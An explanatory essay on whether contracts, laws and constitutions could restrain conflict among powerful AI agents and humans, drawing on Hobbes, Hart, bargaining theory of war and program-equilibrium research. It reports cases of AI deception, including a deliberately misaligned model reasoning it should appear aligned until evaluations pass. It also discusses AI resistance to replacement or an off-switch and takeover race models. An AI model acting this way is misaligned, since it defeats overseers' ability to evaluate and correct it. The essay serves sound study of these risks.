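# Could Constitutions, Contracts and Laws Govern Conflict Among Powerful AI Agents and Humans?

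## What do laws, contracts and constitutions need in order to work?

Contracts, laws and constitutions are the main way people with conflicting aims live near one another without constant violence. They work fairly well for people inside a well-run state, and much less well between states. Whether they could also restrain powerful AI agents in conflicts with each other and with humans is a newer question, though much of the relevant theory predates computers.

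An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and acts in the world with little human direction. It is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers, or humans in general, want it to have. An agent can be misaligned without being malicious. For example, an agent whose only goal is to increase a port's throughput is misaligned with the people living nearby, who also want clean air.

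In a hypothetical region with one electricity grid and a few data centres, a hospital group owns an agent that designs drugs, an investment firm owns one that trades, and the grid operator has one that decides hour by hour where the power goes. A fourth agent has no owner, answers to nobody, and pays for its rented servers by selling programming work. Each agent does better with more processors and electricity, but both are scarce, and residents want the same electricity to heat their homes. The agents could bid against each other, agree on a rota or go to court. They could also break into a rival's servers, corrupt its software, or bribe the technician who maintains them. What would make the peaceful options better for the agents than sabotage or bribery?

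The rota would be a contract, which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined in *Leviathan* (1651) as the mutual transferring of right. The hospital's agent would give up its claim to the afternoon hours and get the trading agent's claim to the night. Unlike a contract, law binds parties who never agreed to it. It consists of general rules, such as a ban on stealing processor time, and officials who decide what the rules are and apply them. A constitution is the set of rules that creates public powers and limits them. The grid's constitution would settle who may make law, who judges disputes, and what the lawmakers and judges may not do.

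AI developers also use the word "constitution" for a written statement of the values they want a model to have. This kind of model constitution works, to the extent that it does, by shaping the goals of a single model. A political constitution works between parties by giving one office the means to stop another, and it has to keep working even when an officeholder has the wrong goals. All four agents on the grid could therefore have admirable model constitutions without being governed by a political constitution.

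### One powerful agent or many

Institutions between agents matter only in a multipolar outcome, a future in which several powerful agents exist and none can overrule all the others. In a unipolar outcome, one agent can overrule all the others. Millidge points out in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that property in a unipolar world would survive only at the whim of the dominant agent. The same would be true of courts and contracts.

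The usual case for a single winner starts from a race. Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, put it into a small model in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. An agent that seeks power has a reason to disable any rival that might later get in its way, and the rival has a reason to prepare its defences. Let LT be the lag between the first agent's start and the second's, AT the time an agent needs to plan and carry out an attack, and DT the time it needs to plan and carry out a defence. Both agents take equally long to become capable of either, so that period cancels out, and the first agent ends up alone whenever

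AT < LT + DT.

In one of their examples, AT is 100, DT is 50 and LT is 51, so the attack comes one unit of time before the defence is ready. Suppose both agents have fewer resources, so that attack and defence each take 50% longer while LT stays at 51. The attack then takes 150 units, but the defence is ready after 75 + 51 = 126, so both agents survive.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that the leader has the advantage. In computer security, an attacker needs only one hole that the defender has missed, and a defender who puts in little effort will miss many, though heavy spending may shift the advantage. For someone who expects the lag to last months, and attacks and defences to take days, their illustrative probabilities put the chance of a unipolar outcome at 0.92 or more, but that figure depends on guesses. The model also assumes that the agents cannot bargain their way out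 of the conflict, even where a deal would leave both better off than a fight, which rules out contracts from the start. In a richer version, the leader weighs the consequences of a failed attack, including lost trade and sanctions from other agents, which institutions can make more severe.

Millidge weakly favours the opposite view and calls his whole analysis highly speculative. He thinks the crucial comparison is between the leader's head start and the time it needs to double its capability by improving itself. If a doubling takes hours, a lead of weeks may be decisive. But training a successor model now seems to take three to six months, so in a close race the leader completes very few rounds before its rivals begin theirs. Chips and power stations are also built at human speed. Returns seem to diminish too, since each equal reduction in a model's error has required doubling the resources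 used in training. He also thinks that computer security generally favours the defender, which contradicts the draft on polarity, though he suspects that an agent far ahead of everyone would be a formidable attacker. An agent that learned continually, without retraining, might also escape the months-long cycle. Neither side has measurements of the quantities that matter most. A multipolar outcome, or at least a long multipolar period, is plausible enough to plan for.

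Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that humans would be safer with a large population of AI agents than with a single winner. Suppose each new agent has a one-in-ten chance of sharing human values. A single winner would then probably not share them, but in a large population about a tenth of the agents would, and humans might find a place in a coalition as small states do. They concede that long wars among agents could kill humans as bystanders. Millidge raises a more serious worry, that the friendly tenth may shrink. Agents that spend part of their effort on human welfare have less left for growth, so competitors that spend nothing on it may outgrow them. In *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024), the research group AI Impacts replies to arguments of this type that AI might also calm some arms races, for example by giving each side better information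 about who is ahead ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Much would depend on the rules under which the agents compete.

### Equality and the need for an authority

Hobbes thought that people with no authority over them would fight, partly because they are equal in the sense that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He argued that people with equal abilities have equal hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want something they cannot share become enemies. Each then has reason to distrust the other, and the most reasonable protection is to strike first. Hobbes named glory, the urge to punish others for a slight, as a third cause of conflict alongside competition and distrust.

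Hobbes counts as war any period when people are known to be ready to fight and nobody has assurance of the contrary, even if no battle takes place. Nobody plants or builds then, because others may come in numbers and take the crop. There is no property, and each person has only what he can get, for as long as he can keep it. A person may reasonably give up his claims if others give up theirs, but anyone who does so alone becomes prey. Promises by themselves help little, because what makes them binding is fear of what will follow a breach. People therefore need what Hobbes calls "a common power to keep them all in awe". On the grid, the trading agent may one night be able to make a fortune by taking back the hours it gave up. On Hobbes's account, it will keep its word that night only if somebody is ready to punish it for breaking it.

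Hobbes noticed that kings fit his argument less neatly. They have no authority above them and face each other like gladiators, with forts, garrisons and spies, yet their subjects can work behind the frontier and escape the misery of lone individuals. Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, suggests that this is because states are artificial bodies. Natural equality among persons leads to conflict, but rough equality of power among states can restrain it, because the frontier guns that prove their hostility may also deter them from acting on it. Jaede presents this as a possibility that earlier commentators had not considered, so it isn't settled, but it is useful here because AI agents are artificial bodies too. An agent that any rival can wipe out overnight is like the lone individual and needs an authority above it, while one that can fortify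 itself is more like a kingdom and might live for a long time in armed peace with its neighbours.

### Hart's five facts

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) considered which facts about human beings give law its content. He imagined that people became invulnerable to each other, with shells like those of giant land crabs, and drew their food from the air. Rules against violence would then lose the special standing they have for humans, and so would the property rules that let crops grow and keep them safe until someone eats them. Because humans are vulnerable and need food, a legal system without such rules would have no point in having any others. Hart also observed that social and legal life depends on people not changing so quickly or irregularly that others can't recognise them as the same individuals over time. He was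 thinking of bodies, but the assumption is far more doubtful for software that its owner can copy or rewrite in minutes.

Hart (1961) developed the fantasy into an argument in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. If people generally want to go on living, he argued, five plain facts about them and their world give them reasons to have certain rules. Each of these facts could have been otherwise.

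Humans can hurt one another and are sometimes inclined to, so law consists largely of prohibitions, above all on killing and injury. An AI agent with copies in a dozen data centres might be almost invulnerable, since losing any one copy would do it little harm, though all twelve may still depend on one power grid or one chip supplier.

Humans are also roughly equal in strength and intelligence. Some are stronger or cleverer, but none can dominate the rest for long without help, because even the strongest has to sleep. It is therefore worthwhile for each person to accept limits in return for the same restraint from others. An AI agent doesn't need sleep and can grow by adding processors, so a lead that would be brief among humans might last or widen.

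Humans have some altruism, but only a limited amount, which makes rules against harming others both necessary and possible. Angels would not need such rules, and devils who were ready to destroy at any cost to themselves could not live by them. Training might place an AI agent much nearer to either extreme than any human is, and an observer might be unable to tell which.

Resources such as food, clothes and shelter are limited too, and take work to produce, so every society needs some form of property, though not necessarily private property. Scarcity also leads to a division of labour, which requires rules that let people create new obligations by selling, exchanging and promising. Someone who breaks a promise can be blamed or punished, so others can rely on promises when they plan. AI agents don't need food, but they do need electricity and chips, and a goal with no natural stopping point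 could make an agent's demand for them endless.

Finally, humans have limited understanding and strength of will. Most can see that restraint benefits them in the long run, but short-term gains tempt everyone at times, and many would give in if nobody caught and punished them. An AI agent might never give in to a passing temptation and still break a rule whenever it correctly calculated that it would gain by doing so.

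The premise about survival needs the same scrutiny as the five facts. An agent might accept its own deletion to achieve its goal, or regard a surviving copy as good enough. A threat to destroy it would then deter it less than the same threat would deter a person.

Of the conditions on the list, approximate equality matters most to the argument. Hobbes thinks it makes an authority necessary, and Hart adds that it also makes one possible, because punishment succeeds only where the supporters of the rules are together stronger than those who break them. If some people were vastly more powerful than others, attempts to punish them would fail and would be at least as dangerous as the wrongs they aimed to suppress. The weak would submit to a strong protector on the best terms they could get. If there were several such protectors, they would be rivals who sometimes fought and otherwise kept the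 peace for fear of defeat, and their rules would cover only matters they did not care to fight over. Hart thought that relations between states had looked like this for centuries. Two agents far more powerful than everyone else on the grid might keep rules about billing but have none about sabotage. Law among the strong would not necessarily protect anyone else either. Hart notes that slave-owning societies had law, and its protections could stop at the dominant group.

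### Rules with and without an outside enforcer

An outside enforcer is a power above the parties that can impose penalties that outweigh the gains from disobedience. One tradition, from Hobbes through Jeremy Bentham to John Austin, treats such a power as the core of law. The essay *Hart's The Concept of Law* describes their view that law consists of duties, which are basically commands from superiors to subjects. On this view, every duty is backed by a sanction that ends in physical force, because people are generally unwilling to do their duty of their own accord.

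A rule is self-enforcing when keeping it is in each party's interest even without an enforcer. Suppose the hospital's agent and the trading agent swap hours every day, and each knows that the other will stop swapping after a single breach. If each gains more from future swaps than from cheating for a day, both will keep to the rota without a court.

Hart argues that law depends on both force and willing obedience. In his account, sanctions assure people who would obey anyway that others will not take advantage of them, and are not the normal motive for obedience. Without that assurance, obedience would be folly except in very small, close-knit societies. Legal force therefore works only if a body of people already supports the law willingly. Millidge hopes for something similar in a multipolar world, where other agents could contain a single rogue much as human societies contain criminals,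 provided that attack is not much easier than defence and enough of the other agents are aligned.

The enforcers must follow rules too. Gardner explains in *Hart, H.L.A. (1907-92)* that, on Hart's theory, every legal system has an ultimate "rule of recognition", which sets the conditions a rule must meet to belong to the system. No legislature ever enacts it. It is a custom that officials, mainly judges, build up while they think they are only applying it. If no higher court makes them follow the custom, then even a system with police and prisons depends on a rule that officials follow without an outside enforcer. A constitution also depends on this kind of compliance, because it has to bind the people who command the police. If the trading agent defies a judge, the judge can order the grid operator to switch off its power. If the grid operator's agent also defies the judge, someone else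 must control the switch, and that arrangement lasts only while those who could seize the switch do better by leaving it alone.

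## Why would capable agents fight when fighting is costly?

Hobbes explained why agents with no authority above them have reasons to attack each other. They also have a strong reason not to, because war destroys things that both sides want. If the trading agent and the hospital's agent can both foresee roughly how a fight over the servers would end, they could agree on a similar division beforehand and keep whatever the fight would have ruined. According to *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), the central puzzle about war is why two states that both know it is destructive fail to find a bargain they would both prefer. The lack of an authority means that nobody stops a state from attacking, but it doesn't explain that failure.

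### Deals that beat war

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies this reasoning to humans and AI agents of roughly human-level power. In one of his examples, two sides dispute a resource, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would destroy 20% of it. The winner would take the remaining 80%, so each side expects 0.5 × 80% = 40% from fighting. Both sides would do better by agreeing to any split that gives each more than 40%, such as 50–50 or 42–58.

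Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general version. Let p be the chance that side A wins, and d the fraction of the resource that war destroys. A will refuse any share below p(1 − d), and B any share below (1 − p)(1 − d). A's share x must therefore satisfy

p(1 − d) ≤ x ≤ p(1 − d) + d.

This range is as wide as d, so some deal is better than war whenever fighting costs anything. In the example, it runs from 40% to 60%.

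The deals in the range need not be fair. If A would win nine times out of ten, its share must be between 72% and 92%, so B might get only 8%. If A were certain to win and war would destroy only 1%, B could get 1% at most, and peace might leave humans in B's position little better off than defeat. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) studies a simpler game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. It limits its analysis to AIs of moderate power for this reason. An AI that could reliably overpower humanity might have nothing to fear from attacking.

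They treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another, but point out that AIs could fight each other without being misaligned. If two rival groups of people each align an AI with their own narrow interests, the AIs inherit the rivalry, and the same calculation applies to them.

### Private information

The even split depended on both sides agreeing about the odds. Suppose each side thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. Each then expects 48 out of 100 from war, and since those add up to only 96, they can still settle. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 56 from war, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

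Fearon adopts the economist John Harsanyi's argument that two rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same odds. If they disagree, they must know different things, and they could settle the disagreement by sharing what they know. In Fearon's account, they don't because each side also wants a good deal, which gives it reasons to exaggerate or hide its strength. Before their war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

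A state's warning that it will fight can be true and still not be believed. In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". In Fearon's model of such exchanges, a warning does not change the risk of war if the state loses nothing by making it. A state that would give in has as much reason to issue the warning as one that would fight, so the listener learns nothing from it. To be believed, a state has to take a step that a bluffer would not take. Mobilising an army may be such a step, but it can also bring the war closer.

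Goldstein expects these difficulties to be worse between humans and AIs. A benchmark may show what percentage of exam questions a model answers correctly, but nobody knows how to turn that percentage into a chance of winning a war. A war between humans and AIs would be the first of its kind, and it might be fought over data and networks. A biological weapon might do nothing to software. Developers have little insight into how a trained model reaches its decisions, and a model that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising elsewhere. It may also act within nanoseconds, which could affect the battle in ways that are hard to foresee.

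If both sides were uncertain in the same way, they could still reach a deal. Goldstein replies that AIs and humans may analyse the same evidence differently, and that many people may keep thinking of AIs as docile tools. Someone who puts the human chance of victory at 100% will see no reason to bargain.

Two AI agents that run on the same underlying model might do better, since they would probably weigh shared evidence alike. But they would still have secrets that lose their value once revealed, as Japan's plan of attack would have. If the trading agent has found a hole in the hospital's security, it can prove its strength only by revealing the hole, and the hospital's agent will then close it.

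### Commitment problems

Hidden information about strength or aims can't explain every war. Powell observes that after a few years of civil war, the two sides usually know each other's strength well. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years. Britain fought in 1939 after it had become more certain of Hitler's aims, though if hidden information were the only cause of war, better knowledge should have led to a settlement. Powell thinks many such wars come from a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but at least one of them can't be trusted to keep it later.

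A change in the balance of power can create the problem by itself. Suppose the trading agent and the hospital's agent both want a data centre that will last for decades and is worth 100 in total, of which a war would destroy 20. The trading agent would win a war today with probability 0.7, but next year the hospital's agent will receive better hardware and the trading agent's chance will fall to 0.3. Striking now is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 to the trading agent. If it waits, the hospital's agent could expect 56 from a war and will insist on at least that much, leaving the trading agent at most 44. The hospital's agent would promise the trading agent 60 today to avoid the war, but nothing would make it keep that promise next year.

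The figure of 44 does not include what the hospital's agent can hand over this year, before the balance changes. Suppose this year's use of the data centre is worth 10 of the 100. The trading agent could take all 10 now and 44% of the remaining 90 later, for a total of 49.6, which is still less than 56. If this year's use were worth 30, the total would be 60.8, and the two could settle. The danger is therefore greatest when the prize is long-lasting. Powell shows that, for parties that care enough about the future, war follows if the change in the odds, multiplied by (1 − d), is greater than d, the share of the prize that fighting would destroy. If that share is a fifth, any sudden change of more than 25 percentage points is enough, and the change in the example is 40.

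Neither agent in this example is mistaken about anything, and neither needs to be malicious. Fearon stresses that the declining side strikes because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, and that it may not expect the rival to attack.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such changes between humans and AIs. First, models have improved predictably as developers used more data and computing power, and developers have a financial incentive to continue. Second, some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew, which worries him more because bargaining can often keep up with gradual change. Third, AIs may come to improve AIs, so that each gain speeds up the next. The evidence on abrupt abilities comes largely from benchmark scores, though, and by his own argument a jump in a score does not necessarily raise the chance of winning a war as sharply. Between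 two AI agents, the advantage might shift each time one of the developers released a new model, and each expected release would give the agent about to fall behind a reason to act first.

A side that is gaining strength sometimes goes to war. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) notes that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War, although standard models predict that a rising side will wait. An AI agent that was gaining on its rivals might also strike early if it expected them to try to stop it.

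The advantage of striking first can cause a similar problem even when neither side is rising. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two evenly matched agents each have a 70% chance of winning if they strike first, and war again destroys 20 of 100. A surprise attack is then worth 56 to either agent, so a stable peace would have to give each at least 56, which is impossible because there is only 100 to divide. Fearon doubts that the advantage of surprise has often been this large between states, and thinks it has mostly made other disputes harder to settle. It could be larger between software agents if a single undiscovered flaw let one disable the other, though researchers disagree about whether computer security favours the attacker.

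Guarding against attack is also expensive. In a 1953 letter, President Eisenhower worried that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might itself drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell uses the letter to show how a secure peace can be worse than fighting. Suppose two evenly matched agents split a prize of 100 equally, and each must spend 15 over the years on defending its half. Each keeps 35, while a war that let the winner stop spending on defence would be worth 40 to each on average. Both would be better off if they cut their defences together, if each could trust the other to do so.

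### Stakes that confer power

Carrying out some bargains changes the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a few tiny islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. Fearon suggests that this fear may have contributed to a war that neither side wanted.

Goldstein sees the same difficulty in two likely disputes between humans and AIs. An AI may want to improve itself, since greater ability would help with almost any goal, and humans may want to keep a working off-switch. Either concession would weaken the side that made it in the next round of bargaining. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because allowing even a little would shift power slightly.

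In Powell's analysis, the declining side can do better by conceding than by fighting if each concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. Self-improvement in small steps that both sides could observe might therefore not lead to war. But many small steps could still leave humans with very little, even without a war. A working off-switch is harder to introduce gradually, since it might reduce an AI's chance of winning from fair to almost none. Two AI agents would face a similar problem over the main switch of the electricity grid, because whichever controlled it could cut off the other's power.

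### Stakes that can't be divided

Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in theory make war rational, but he doubts that it often does. Only one prince could take the Spanish throne, for example, and a dispute over which one set off the Franco-Prussian war of 1870. But the loser of such a dispute can receive money or a concession on another matter, or the parties can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

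Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If two evenly matched sides want a prize worth 100 that can't be split, and war would destroy 20 of its value, each side expects 40 from fighting but 50 from a fair coin toss. But after the toss, the loser can either accept nothing or start a war from which it expects 40. The coin toss prevents war only if something makes the loser respect the result.

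Disputes between AI agents might be indivisible because of an agent's goals as well as the nature of the prize. An agent that needs nine tenths of a region's processors to do anything it values would reject an even split, though it would still prefer a lottery to a war with the same odds. Between humans and an AI, the most obvious indivisible issue is whether to replace the AI with a version that has different goals. Even then, the developer could negotiate by offering to delay the replacement or keep a stored copy for later use, but the AI would have to believe that the developer would keep its word.

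### Limits on a war that has started

Wars also differ in how far they spread. China and the United States fought each other in Korea without attacking each other's homelands. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as an assurance game, in which each side does best by matching what it expects the other to do. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both escalate. If only one escalates, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0.

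The two sides can settle on restraint only if they expect the same limit. The economist Thomas Schelling called such limits focal points, meaning solutions that stand out to everybody even without discussion. Examples include a coastline and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. It helps if the limit matters to both sides, since each can then respond to a breach by breaching it too.

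Goldstein fears that humans and AIs will have few lines of this sort. If any AI can be put to military use, there may be no AI civilians to protect in exchange for protecting human ones. AIs may have no territory, and their data centres may be in human cities, where attacking them would kill residents. Fearon is less worried about games of this type and thinks a small number of states could usually solve them by talking. Talking would probably help humans and AIs too, but both sides would still need to recognise the same limit and be able to detect when it was broken.

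Two AI agents may find it easier to agree on limits with each other, because each has servers, backups and a power supply to lose. They might agree to leave each other's last backup alone, but that might do nothing to protect the people who live near the servers.

### Four remedies

Based on this diagnosis, Goldstein proposes that humans get better at measuring AI capabilities, limit how quickly those capabilities grow, make AIs more like humans, and give AIs a role in democratic politics.

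Better measurement would include simulated conflicts, tests of abilities that matter in war, and research into how models reach decisions. But an AI that knows it is being tested has the usual reasons to misrepresent itself. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic produced a deliberately misaligned version of Claude, which reasoned that it should appear aligned until it had passed every evaluation. Accurate measurement could also show humans that they are about to fall behind, and in the data-centre example this knowledge makes striking first attractive.

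A limit on growth, such as a ban on AIs improving AIs, addresses that danger directly. Preventing sudden jumps would matter more than limiting total growth. But the limit is itself a promise that each developer or agent would gain by secretly breaking. Fearon points to a practice from classical European diplomacy that might help. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, which made a preventive attack less tempting. An agent pulling ahead could similarly transfer processors to its rivals, though an advantage in skill would be harder to give away.

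Greater similarity between humans and AIs is meant to help them agree on the odds of winning and set limits on a war. Goldstein suggests clearly separating civilian from military AIs, and giving an AI state physical territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war could be fought over a border. He also mentions published price lists, an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, which might match each human city to a cluster of processors. Elsewhere he recommends a variety of AI designs to make it harder for AIs to unite against humans, but this could also make it harder for AIs to understand each other and keep their own wars limited.

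The case for democratic participation rests on the finding that democracies almost never fight one another. AIs could become citizens of existing democracies or form a democratic state of their own. All the evidence comes from states run by humans, so this is the most speculative of the four proposals.

### Would smarter agents always find the deal?

There is a good case that these are human failings and that sufficiently intelligent agents would settle every dispute. They could work through thousands of possible trades, combine several disputes into one settlement, and use lotteries for whatever they couldn't divide. Fearon thinks that limited reasoning may cause more disagreement about military strength than secrets do. A good reasoner would become less confident of winning when a rival refused to back down, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had done so during a crisis.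 Secrets and mistrust also don't always lead to war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

Even a perfect reasoner may choose to risk war. Suppose the trading agent can make one final offer over a prize of 100, and expects to get 40 from fighting. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the hospital's agent would accept 40, and a 20% chance that it would fight if offered less than 45. A safe offer of 45 leaves the trading agent with 55. An offer of 40 is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 on average, so the trading agent does slightly better by offering 40 and accepting a 20% chance of war. More intelligence wouldn't change that choice unless it also revealed the lowest offer the hospital's agent would accept, and the hospital's agent may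 be equally good at hiding that.

Intelligence does even less to prevent fighting when power is about to change hands. In the data-centre example, both agents know the odds and reason correctly, and that reasoning leads the trading agent to attack. The best counterargument is that smarter agents would foresee the problem and find a way to commit themselves in advance. If the hospital's agent could prove today that its upgraded successor would still hand over the promised share, the trading agent would have no reason to attack. But an agent's ability to give such a proof depends on more than its intelligence. People can't prove what they will want next year either, and for everyday dealings they rely on contracts that a court will enforce.

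## Can artificial agents make binding agreements with each other?

Software agents may have a substitute for courts, because one program can read another's instructions before dealing with it. Agents might also put down deposits that a payment program takes from any agent that breaks the agreement, or hand a disputed resource to a new agent that they build together.

Suppose the hospital's agent and the trading agent agree to leave each other's processors alone for one night. If both keep the agreement, each gets a payoff of 2, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent does better by cheating no matter what the other does, but both prefer keeping the agreement to both cheating. The agents will never deal with each other again, so neither can punish the other later.

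### Programs that read each other

In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that chooses on its behalf. A computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text. Suppose both agents submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each agent gets 2. If the trading agent submits a program with any other text, the hospital's program cheats and the trading agent gets at most 1. Neither agent can gain by changing its program alone, and Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

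The method also works for larger groups and other games, with each program containing a punishment for each player who might submit a different program. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. These outcomes can be very unequal.

Matching texts exactly is fragile, because two programs with the same rule will cheat each other if their programmers used different languages. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. The paper studies a program called FairBot, which can cooperate with programs written differently from itself. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it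 finds one and cheats if it doesn't.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Write □A for "there is a proof of A". The argument has four steps.

1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the first does, so □A → B. By the same reasoning, □B → A.
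2. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each half, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X", it can also prove X.
4. With "A and B" as X, the system can prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each finds a proof and cooperates.

Neither program has to wait for the other, because each searches for a proof and never runs the other. FairBot also can't end up cooperating with a program that defects against it, provided that its formal system proves only true statements.

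FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3 by cheating. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. Their alternative, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the other program would cheat a program that always cheats. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it cheats programs that always cooperate, so its owner gains at their expense.

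A real program can't search for a proof forever. Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that two FairBots with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is high enough, but both cheat if it is too low. How high the limit must be in practice is an open problem, according to Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026). Other researchers have now used a computer to check proofs of this kind of cooperation.

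Some researchers prefer programs that simulate each other. Two such programs would normally simulate each other endlessly, but the chain ends if each has a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation. With a 5% chance, it ends after about twenty levels on average. The last simulated program cooperates, the one above it copies that choice, and so on up to the real programs. A program that always cheats against one of these programs would get 3 in one case out of twenty and 1 in the rest. Its average would be 1.1, compared with the 2 it would get by cooperating.

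Language models can already predict how some programs will behave by reading their code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code's class names gave no hints, and 84% when nearly all the names were meaningless strings. That is impressive for 2025 models, but an agent that misjudged about one partner in eight would be taking a considerable risk. The task was also easier than predicting how a program would treat an opponent that reads its code.

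In a further experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten rounds and could read the opponent's previous program before writing each new one. Some had instructions to deceive when it benefited them. Only these copies regularly wrote programs mainly to mislead the opponent, but they did not do much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated evolution among these types of agent, honest cooperators could persist in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their own payoff displaced them.

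### What reading the code leaves unproved

In Tennenholtz's model, a computer that both players trust runs the submitted programs, so each player knows that the program it reads is the one that will act. On the grid, however, the trading agent could show the hospital's agent a FairBot and run something else. Special hardware can certify which program a processor has loaded, but the hospital's agent must then trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine, so the agreement still relies partly on outside authority.

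The trading agent's owner might also rewrite it an hour after the inspection. A proof about the inspected program holds for the length of a rota that lasts years only if nobody can change the program, or if every later version has to pass the same test. Freezing the program would prevent its owner from fixing security holes. Whether a court should hold a rewritten agent to its predecessor's promises is a separate problem.

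It is unclear what counts as "the code" of a language model. The model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to prove a useful theorem about that behaviour. An agent could get round this by handing one decision to a short program that others can read, as the models did in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. But a proof that the short program will release the processors at midnight would not show whether the agent behind it is bribing the technician.

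### Deposits and automatic payment

With a deposit, the hospital's agent needs to know less about the trading agent's mind, because the deposit makes cheating less rewarding. Suppose each agent deposits 2 with a payment program. If only one agent cheats, the program transfers its deposit to the victim. The cheat now gets 3 − 2 = 1, and the victim gets 0 + 2 = 2. Each agent therefore gets 2 by keeping the agreement and 1 by cheating, whatever the other does. Any deposit greater than 1 would make keeping the agreement the better choice.

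The same device could in principle solve the problem of shifting power. In the data-centre example, the hospital's agent promised the trading agent 60 out of 100 but would soon be strong enough to give it only 44. Breaking the promise would gain the hospital's agent 16, so a deposit of more than 16 would make the promise worth keeping. The hospital's agent would need to have that much in advance, and the deposit would have to be held by somebody it could not overpower. If its new hardware also allowed it to break into the payment system, the deposit would no longer protect the trading agent.

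The payment program also needs evidence of whether the agents kept their agreement. It can read a log of processor hours fairly easily. But if the hospital's cooling system fails, it can't distinguish sabotage from a worn-out pump, so it needs an outside report, and the agents may bribe or hack whoever supplies it. The arrangement also fails when an agent could gain more by cheating than it would lose in its deposit. If the trading agent could make a fortune in one night, only an equally large deposit would stop it, and the agent couldn't spend that money on processors.

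*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested payments of this kind on six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points. In the contract condition, the models proposed payments that depended on what each player did, voted on the proposals, and then played under the winning one. The study compared contracts with repeated play, with information about a stranger's past behaviour, and with a mediator that plays for those who delegate to it. Scores run from 0%, the payoff when everybody cheats, to 100%, the payoff when everybody cooperates.

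| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation among strangers, detailed history | 23% |
| Reputation among strangers, simple history | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract with payments | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best. The average fell to 2% with no arrangement in place, but rose to 99% or more with repetition, mediation or contracts. This is encouraging evidence that competition need not drive out cooperative agents, since the result depended on the rules. The contracts did not benefit every model equally, though. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114%, more than universal cooperation would have given it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56% and was sometimes "overly nice".

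The experiment's software carried out every payment. No model could hide its money, dispute the facts or attack the payment system, so the 80% measures how well models use a contract that a third party enforces.

### A successor that both sides build

Two agents could also stop being rivals by building a new agent that cares about both their goals, handing it the data centre, and shutting themselves down or giving up any claim. Nobody would then be left to break the agreement. The new agent could weight each goal according to the present balance of power. If the hospital's agent also signed over the hardware it expected next year, the trading agent would no longer need to fear how the hospital's agent would use it.

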